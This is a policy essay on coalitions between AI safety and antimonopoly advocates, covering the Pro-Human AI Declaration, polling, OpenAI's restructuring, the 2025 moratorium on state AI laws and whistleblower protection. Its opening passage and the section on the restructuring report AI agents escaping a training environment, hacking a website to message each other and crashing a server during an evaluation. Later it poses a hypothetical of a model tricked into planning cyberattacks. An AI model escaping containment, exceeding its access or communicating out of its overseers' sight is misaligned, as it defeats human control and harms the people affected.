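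Observers called this the first real loss of control over an AI system. But in September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks without disclosing it. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

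The German incident probably did the most to weaken the case for voluntary disclosure, because it showed that the public might learn of a failure only when a journalist discovered it. Soon afterwards, the Senate letter that ARI published said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and called for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards.

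After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *AISN #81* reports that public attention to AI risk then surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Safety advocates could now quote the companies' own staff when arguing that the companies should not be left to decide alone.

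Safety groups wanted legislation before the incidents, and had co-sponsored SB 53 a year earlier. That bill mainly made companies disclose what they were doing, but by September 2026 the groups wanted the government to decide what was safe enough. They also had new allies in the attorneys general of 23 states. According to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), the attorneys general cited the Hugging Face attack when they asked Congress for federal oversight, and wanted people "unburdened by profit maximization" to make safety decisions.

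The companies themselves began asking for rules. On 11 September, Euronews published *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). A week later, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the leaders of all the major AI companies had called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation. The race argument predicts this, because a company that would like to be careful but doesn't trust its rivals should want a law that binds them all. But a company hoping for regulatory capture would make the same request. These motives are easier to tell apart once there is a bill, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to be careful should accept rules that burden it as much as they burden its smaller competitors.

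## The argument for a single agenda

Some advocates think the AI safety and antimonopoly camps are fighting the same problem: a few AI companies make decisions that endanger everyone else, and nobody outside those companies can stop them. If so, the two camps should campaign together even though they fear different things.

### One problem or two

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few companies decide which advanced AI systems to build and release.
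2. Those decisions can badly hurt people who had no say in them.
3. Nobody outside the companies can reliably stop a bad decision.
4. Anyone who fears the harm, whatever kind it is, should therefore want outsiders to gain power over the companies.

Early versions of the argument appeared in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, as an attempt to reconcile safety advocates with people worried about harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. These groups disagreed about how capable AI would become, but they don't need to settle that to accept the argument. A crude system could kill millions if an army connected it to nuclear weapons, and a superintelligent one might kill millions without being ordered to. Either way, restraining the companies that build such systems would reduce the danger. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a newer alliance of more than 50 organisations, makes a similar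 case against "a handful of corporations".

The third step of the argument looked stronger after OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' attack on a German website. But "nobody" is an exaggeration, because state attorneys general have forced OpenAI to change its plans.

The first step is harder to defend. If a court split OpenAI into ten equally reckless companies, antimonopoly advocates would have less to complain about, but many safety advocates would be more frightened. If one company built all advanced AI under strict government inspection, some safety advocates might accept that, but hardly any antimonopoly advocates would. The camps therefore share a complaint about the lack of outside control, which they can hold without agreeing on how many companies there should be. This gives them a reason to work together on laws that let outsiders inspect, punish or overrule a company, but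 it doesn't help them decide whether to break one up.

Supporters of the same first law can also disagree about the second because they expect different amounts of harm from AI. Someone who expects AI to do about as much damage as cars will want recalls and compensation, and will weigh the damage against the benefits. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may want development to stop.

Safety advocates have a practical reason to want allies, because anger at AI companies is a much more popular cause than existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

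### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most ambitious attempt to write down a common agenda is the Pro-Human AI Declaration. After several drafting workshops, the coalition behind it met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people came, none of whom knew who else would be there until they entered the room. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and allies of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

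The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because corporate interests had come to dominate other meetings on AI's effects on society. In 2017 the institute had invited people from the industry to its conference at Asilomar in California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the resulting principles. Leaving the companies out made regulatory capture less likely, and it also meant that nobody at the meeting would have to comply with the result.

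The institute wrote the preamble itself, according to its page *Keep The Future Human* (2026). Participants then approved 33 principles, each with at least 94% support.

Endorsers from the safety camp include Encode, ControlAI and PauseAI, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. From the antimonopoly side came Public Citizen, whose two co-presidents also signed personally, Ralph Nader, the Economic Security Project and the Tech Oversight Project. These principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* bear most directly on the two camps' concerns:

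- *Monopolies.* AI monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship must be avoided".
- *Bailouts.* AI companies should get neither government bailouts nor exemptions from regulatory oversight.
- *Capture.* AI companies must not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them.
- *Superintelligence.* Governments should prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support.
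- *Liability.* Developers and deployers should be legally liable for defects, false claims about what a system can do, and inadequate safety controls. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm should face criminal penalties.

The superintelligence principle is much more definite than the one on monopolies. It calls for a prohibition and sets conditions for ending it. The monopoly principle doesn't define a monopoly or specify what anyone should do about one. It may oppose only monopolies that stifle innovation. Barnett, who thinks AI partnerships mostly help competition, could probably sign it.

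Liability, the subject of several bills in Congress, is a better example of agreement on substance. Safety advocates support it because it makes carelessness more expensive, and antimonopoly advocates because it stops powerful companies from leaving others to pay for the damage they cause.

### What the poll measured

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, conducted online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The main question was a choice between two visions of AI. The table summarizes both, and the full wording is in the institute's *AI Principles* (2026).

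| Subject | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "AI should serve people, not replace them" | "AI progress should move fast" |
| Control | Humans stay in charge, with "real control, clear limits" | Safety comes mainly from engineering, real-world testing and rapid improvement |
| Market power | Society prevents AI from "concentrating power in a few hands" | Heavy rules "lock in incumbents", so policy should keep barriers low |
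| Liability | Companies are accountable for harm | Liability stays narrow |
| Children and families | Society protects them from manipulation and dependence | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | People have strong rights over their data | Not mentioned |
| Share choosing it | 80% | 10% |

The other 10% were unsure. In *New Poll* (2026), the institute called the result a "clear public mandate" and reported that 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters had chosen Statement A.

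The wording probably increased support for Statement A. It combines several popular causes and mentions no drawbacks, so a parent who worries only about chatbots would choose it without having any view on monopolies. Anyone who wanted strict safety testing but narrow liability had no suitable option. Respondents had also just answered five similar questions, each with a protective statement first and a permissive one second, which may have encouraged them to keep choosing the first.

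Statement B also contains the antimonopoly argument that heavy rules can protect dominant companies. A voter who agreed with the antimonopoly camp about both concentrated power and regulatory capture would have found one of those views in each statement.

Support was lower on narrower questions. When the poll asked about principles one at a time, 69% agreed that AI monopolies must be avoided and the same share agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, with 24% unsure on each. By comparison, 83% wanted powerful systems to have an off-switch, and 14% were unsure. Each camp's most distinctive demand therefore has majority support, but many voters are undecided.

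Naming an enforcer may reduce support further. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% would support a federal agency to regulate AI.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

The fight over OpenAI's legal structure was a more practical test of cooperation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become an ordinary *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A separate nonprofit would do philanthropy. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, pointed out that this nonprofit would have no explicit role in AI safety.

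Both camps objected, though they wanted different things. In January 2024, Public Citizen had asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit still served its charitable purpose and, if it didn't, to dissolve it and give its assets to an independent charity. Safety advocates generally wanted the nonprofit to keep control, because directors with no duty to make money for investors might be more willing to hold back a dangerous model. Encode filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the change in court.

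In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". Also in April, former OpenAI employees and prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed Not For Private Gain's open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. In August, another open letter asked OpenAI to disclose how the new structure would affect its charitable commitments.

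In June 2025, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, published *The OpenAI Files*, the clearest example of joint work. It collected documents and former insiders' accounts about OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's honesty, conflicts of interest and safety practices. The two groups could use the same evidence for different arguments. For example, removing the cap on profits would both let investors accumulate more wealth and give them more reason to tolerate risk.

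OpenAI's response brought its critics closer together. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, a community charity. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home to demand private messages to California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that it wanted to know who was funding its opponents. That might justify questions about Encode's donors, but it's a poor reason to ask for messages about state legislation or to subpoena groups that had taken no part in the case.

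OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. That October, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the terms. An update by staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, published by Not For Private Gain (2026), assessed how well OpenAI had kept its commitments by early September 2026.

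| Commitment | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | In force |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission and ignore investors' profits | In the company's charter, but "potentially noncompliant" in practice |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release | The committee had formally requested two delays |
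| Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors do not sit on the company's board | Only one, with the deadline in late October |
| The company reports publicly each year on progress towards its mission | First report still to come |

The nonprofit also received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). But Robert Weissman, a co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". It was a loss compared with the nonprofit's original powers, but a big improvement on the December 2024 proposal.

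It is hard to say how much of that improvement the campaign achieved. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, before most of the open letters. She credits the change of plan to pressure from her office and California's. OpenAI said it had listened to civic leaders as well as the attorneys general.

The Hugging Face attack then tested the new arrangement. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier failures. The committee is made up of part-time board members and has no publicly known staff. It can halt a release, but that power is of little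 use when a model causes damage during testing, unless someone warns the committee in time.

Antimonopoly advocates gained less from the settlement. Neither state's published terms limit OpenAI's market power, its partnership with Microsoft or its treatment of competitors. The attorneys general were supervising a charity, so they asked whether OpenAI would serve its mission and whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. They can't supervise Google or Microsoft this way, because neither company was ever a charity.

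### Principles without an enforcer

The main objection to a single agenda is that the camps stop agreeing when someone has to write the details, as the OpenAI campaign illustrates. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* agreed only "with the spirit" of its principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted with its signature that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

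The principles could conflict once they are worked out in detail. To prohibit superintelligence, a government would have to define it, inspect data centres and decide who may train the largest models. If only a few rich companies could afford to satisfy the inspectors, the prohibition would strengthen their hold on the market. To prevent monopolies, a government might force the leading company to share its technology, which would put more developers close to the frontier and perhaps make them race harder.

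Critics of corporate power may also distrust the enforcement safety advocates prefer. In the AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West, then the institute's managing director, feared that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as before without real liability.

The objection goes too far if it treats every principle as a slogan. One principle would require an independent body to review any highly autonomous AI system that may be hard to control before anyone develops it, and would give that body authority to prohibit development. Public Citizen and Demand Progress's Education Fund both endorsed this principle, which is close to licensing. They might still oppose a particular licensing bill, but they can't easily object to letting a regulator sometimes refuse permission.

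Supporters of the declaration reply that a shared minimum is useful even without the details. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped draft it, told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself. An alliance with other unions, religious groups and political opponents would be harder to ignore, and it had to start with a statement of principles.

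This reply works best when the aim is to block something. Legislators can refuse a bailout, or refuse to let companies blame their AI for harm, without creating a new agency. Similarly, Public Citizen and the safety groups could all oppose OpenAI's first plan without agreeing on what should become of the nonprofit. But after that plan failed, the attorneys general wrote the alternative, which was mostly about safety.

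By September 2026 the coalition had moved closer to elected politicians. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that senators Bernie Sanders and Marsha Blackburn would join Bannon and Coxon at a "Pro-Human Assembly" organised by the Future of Life Institute, but thought it "far from settled" whether such alliances would produce policy. The declaration doesn't rank its principles, so a legislator could still divide its supporters by pairing a ban on superintelligence with licences that only the largest companies could afford.

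## Opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. AI safety groups and antimonopoly groups signed the same letters against this moratorium. The signers included the two antimonopoly specialists, the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, so the two camps agreed even if only specialists count as antimonopoly advocates.

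### What the House text would have blocked

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the moratorium on 11 May as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea the year before. The House passed the bill later that month by 215 votes to 214 (Washington Examiner, *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

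The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The definition of an automated decision system covered any process derived from statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell thought this might include insurance algorithms and the models behind utility prices (Cantwell, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*).

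The bill exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Cantwell (2025) expected that states could still prosecute people who spread sexually explicit deepfakes, but that victims would lose the right to sue them under state laws on AI-generated images.

The moratorium also exempted laws that make AI easier to use, for example by speeding up permits, as long as they put no special burden on AI. The House version required a law to meet both conditions, so an ordinary consumer protection law wouldn't have qualified. A state would have had to argue that such a law didn't regulate AI at all.

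### The broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority but restricts provisions unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. His 5 June version offered $500 million for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). By late June the text used the term "temporary pause" for the moratorium, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025).

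The money would have come through BEAD, an existing $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband internet, and senators disagreed about how much BEAD funding a state could lose. According to Cruz's summary for the Senate Commerce Committee, the conditions applied only to states that voluntarily took some of the new $500 million. Cantwell argued that they would freeze the whole programme. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) found that an early draft did let the government take back grants it had already awarded. They also thought companies could probably sue a state that broke the pause, because courts had allowed similar lawsuits over state airline rules.

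Cruz's committee then changed the text. Bullock's follow-up, also called *The AI moratorium* (2025), concluded that a state could now safely refuse the new money, but a state that took any and then enforced an AI law could lose all its broadband grants. This looks like a bad bargain for a state like Utah, which already had an allocation of $317 million. If the government had shared out the new money in the same proportions, Utah would have risked the whole $317 million to gain less than $4 million.

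Even some supporters of a moratorium objected to tying it to broadband funding. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* (2025) welcomed a moratorium but warned that the link could harm innovation in both AI and broadband. The funding condition would also have been a poor way to get uniform rules because, as Bullock noted, rich states that wanted to regulate AI, such as California and New York, could have turned down the money and kept regulating.

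### Whether the compromise would have saved the ELVIS Act

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was one of four Republicans who opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate, according to the IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people, including the state's many musicians, against imitations of their voices. On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that seemed to protect the act. The pause would last five years, and states could keep enforcing some laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of someone's name or voice. However, the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

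| | House, May | Senate, late June | Cruz-Blackburn, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| States affected | All | Those that took new broadband money | Those that took new broadband money |
| Risk to existing broadband grants | None | Loss of all of them | Loss of all of them |
| General laws that also affect AI | Exempt only if they promoted AI | Exempt | Exempt unless they burdened AI unduly or disproportionately |

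Suppose a Nashville singer sued a company whose AI product imitated her voice. A court would have had to work through these questions:

1. *Did Tennessee take any of the new money?* If not, the pause wouldn't apply and she could sue as before.
2. *Does the ELVIS Act regulate AI?* Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, describes it as a ban on copying a voice by any technological means, so her lawyers could say that it regulates copying. The company could reply that Tennessee passed it because of AI.
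3. *Is it one of the listed laws?* Yes, because the list included rights over a person's voice.
4. *Must a listed law also pass the burden test?* Probably. In another commentary called *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock argued that a comma before the test made it apply to the whole list.
5. *Does the Act burden AI disproportionately?* Arnold and Bullock thought so, because AI companies would bear almost all of its effects.

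The singer would therefore probably have lost. Her best argument was that Congress can't have meant to exempt a law and then take the exemption away in the same sentence. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* interpreted the text in her favour, as naming some of the general laws that states could keep. But she would have had to win an expensive argument about federal law before a court considered whether anyone had copied her voice.

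A safety law would have been less likely to be exempt. SB 53, then still a bill, imposed duties specifically on AI developers, so Bullock thought a court would probably not consider it generally applicable. The compromise included a disputed exemption for laws protecting musicians and children but none for AI safety laws.

### What each camp objected to

AI safety and antimonopoly advocates first opposed the moratorium together in a letter to the House on 19 May. Demand Progress was listed first among about 140 signatories, which included the American Economic Liberties Project, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and Encode. The letter, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), warned about rent-setting algorithms, discrimination, and AI that could help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. The signatories acknowledged that they would disagree about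 other parts of the bill.

Two days later, 77 groups sent congressional leaders a letter mostly about children. Common Sense Media (2025), which reviews media for families, led the effort with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. They feared the moratorium would block state rules on sexualised AI companions and social media algorithms, along with protection for whistleblowers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen also ran a petition, which gained more than 25,000 signatures in its first two weeks. *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* (MacKenzie, 2025) sets out their reasons, which overlapped a lot. Accountable Tech blamed companies' "race to the bottom", a complaint either camp might make, while Public Citizen stressed that states had acted when the federal government had done almost nothing.

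On 30 June, more than 130 groups wrote to the Senate about the Cruz-Blackburn compromise. Their main objection was that many of the supposedly exempt laws "burden AI systems by design", a phrase quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The signatories included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and antimonopoly specialists.

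The American Economic Liberties Project gave the most distinctly antimonopoly reasons. In *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025), the group's lawyer Lee Hepner said the bill would shield "Big Tech monopolies" and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Competing landlords who follow the same recommendations can raise rents together without meeting. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned such software, and Cantwell expected the moratorium to block those bans.

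The group also connected the moratorium to trade policy. Its Rethink Trade programme had found nearly 50 state policies on AI and children's online safety, some only proposed, that the technology industry was also trying to override through international trade agreements. If that is right, defeating one bill in Congress would not have ended the threat to state laws. The group saw both efforts as ways for powerful companies to escape accountability, which helps explain why an antimonopoly group would defend laws that don't mention competition.

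Safety advocates' distinctive reason for opposing the moratorium was how much AI might change in ten years. Anthropic's Amodei, though an AI executive, made this argument in an opinion article quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

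Safety groups rarely made this argument so directly. Encode talked about deepfake pornography and fraud, and the May letter to the House mentioned biological weapons once, at the end of a list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophic risk, complained in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) that hardly anyone had mentioned it. He also thought opponents of a bad bill could fairly use any sound objection to it, even if that objection was not their main concern.

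This makes it harder to tell whether the safety groups would have tolerated a moratorium that spared child-safety laws. Three weeks after the Senate vote, Encode rejected any moratorium by joining Public Citizen and the American Economic Liberties Project in signing Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which told Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had signed the similar letter in May, did not sign this one.

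### The argument over a patchwork of laws

Supporters of the moratorium mostly argued that AI companies operate nationally and need national rules. The National Association of Manufacturers wanted to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork of AI regulations that could stifle innovation", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Cruz objected to giving one state "the power to set AI rules for the entire country", in a statement published with MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025). This is a fair complaint about democracy as well as cost, because if a company changes its model everywhere to comply with California law, people in Ohio live under a rule made by legislators they can't vote out.

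Thierer spoke of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*. That seems to exaggerate the problem, because the Washington Examiner counted about 1,000 bills that were "enacted or pending", and companies don't have to comply with pending bills.

The argument about small firms should matter most to antimonopoly advocates. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which repeated the general case for preemption in January 2026, says large companies can absorb the cost of complying with many different laws, but "smaller companies and new market entrants cannot". Narrow state laws can avoid much of this cost, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold, though laws on hiring or chatbots may well apply to a start-up.

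Microsoft, Meta and other major technology companies also supported the moratorium, which was their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). They had less reason to want state laws gone if they expected those laws to protect them from smaller competitors. But their lobbying doesn't refute the argument that state laws would protect them, because a rule can burden a large company and still burden a start-up much more.

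Supporters of the moratorium also invoked China. Ryan Fournier, who ran Students for Trump and worked for an AI start-up, said it would stop Democratic states from "handing our future to Communist China" (AP, *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*). Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, answered that conservatives shared the goal of beating China but disagreed about how to do it. The China argument is stronger against some state laws than others. Restricting the training of frontier models might slow American developers, but it's hard to see how a ban on rent-setting software would help China.

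Much of this dispute is about whether states should be able to regulate AI while Congress does nothing. States can currently regulate until Congress overrides them. The moratorium would have made the rules they had already passed unenforceable, whether or not Congress ever replaced them. Mowshowitz pointed out that Congress could instead override particular state laws once they caused problems.

Supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write a good national law. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance argued that the moratorium would instead give "Big Tech all the leverage to stop federal legislation". Hiner's prediction seems more plausible, because companies facing fifty sets of state rules have a strong reason to accept a federal law that replaces them, and the moratorium would remove that reason.

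### Who defeated it

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, but the contest had been much closer. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Republican leaders seemed to have enough votes on the morning of 30 June, after Blackburn had agreed to the compromise. That evening Blackburn withdrew, saying it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were also opposed, which left the Senate evenly split until Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, gave the opponents a majority.

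Most other Republicans joined the opposition only when the moratorium was already certain to fail. Mowshowitz reports that Neil Chilson, who supports light regulation, described the nearly unanimous vote as a way to save face. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI.

Republicans had several reasons to rebel:

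- *State officials.* Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the provision. So did 40 attorneys general and 260 state legislators, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.
- *Child-safety groups.* Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also lobbied senators, as the Associated Press reported in Sentinel Colorado (2025).
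- *Populists.* Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, went on Steve Bannon's show to denounce an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times, and that he had urged Trump's advisers not to support the moratorium. Trump never endorsed it publicly.

Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute credited Bannon and Davis with the victory. Advocacy groups seldom credit others with a victory, so this is fairly good evidence that the safety camp didn't think it had decided the vote. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind.

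The two camps may have helped more by explaining what was wrong with the compromise. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis that Sunday night, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned about the ELVIS Act, and the 30 June letter repeated the point to the whole Senate. Blackburn later cited "problems with the language". The timing is consistent with their having influenced her, but she could have heard the same objection from Tennessee's musicians or her own lawyers.

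Hostility to powerful companies mattered more than fear of catastrophe. Thierer called Republicans' "animus surrounding Big Tech" the "differentiating factor". But that hostility was only partly about monopoly. Davis complained about copyright, harm to children and the censorship of conservatives, and those complaints would still apply if Google had many equal competitors.

The moratorium would probably have failed even without either camp's organisations, because the pressure on the few Republicans who mattered came mainly from their own side. It might well have passed if Blackburn had kept to the deal, and Cruz said it would have "passed easily". Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America gave more credit to the breadth of the opposition, which ran from the Teamsters union to the National Association of Evangelicals, according to CalMatters (2025). The two camps helped broaden the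 opposition, and Encode helped lead two of the letters.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in November. House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Trump backed the idea online the next day, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a protest letter from 36 state and territorial attorneys general of both parties. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

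Meanwhile, someone leaked a draft executive order that would achieve some of the same aims without Congress. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) condemned it as another gift to large technology companies. Trump signed a very similar order on 11 December (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). It required officials to list state AI laws they considered objectionable and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States with such laws could also lose broadband funding.

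An executive order is much weaker than the moratorium would have been. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) pointed out that it "can't wipe out enacted state laws". To block one, the administration has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it. States short of money might still back down before a court rules. But companies that wanted the certainty of a single national rule still needed Congress. In 2026, some members of Congress offered federal safety rules in return for limits on state laws, which divided the moratorium's opponents.

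## Whistleblower protection for AI employees

In June 2025, while the fight over the moratorium was still going on, groups from both camps also asked the Senate to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid employers to punish workers who report certain dangers from AI. The bill was easier to agree on than most because a company could comply simply by not retaliating. Even Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whom *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) calls the driving force behind the moratorium, introduced a House version.

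### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help employees of publicly traded AI companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. California's general whistleblower law applies to every industry but protects only reports of illegal acts. Federal employees are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. No federal law gives workers at private AI companies the same protection.

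Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety testers find that users could trick its new model into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but until then it is very uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal. A tester fired for telling a government agency might therefore have no legal remedy.

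### OpenAI's exit agreements

The demand for a new law grew out of a dispute about contracts. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it, even based on public facts. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

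A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They feared harms ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wrote that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

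Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required workers to get the company's approval before telling federal authorities anything, and made them give up any reward for reporting. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office obtained the complaint, wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements.

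OpenAI says it has since corrected the contracts, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that it also set up an anonymous hotline for staff. But Bullock and Arnold point out that one company's promise doesn't stop others from writing similar contracts. A court might refuse to enforce them, but few employees want to risk being sued.

### What the federal bill would protect

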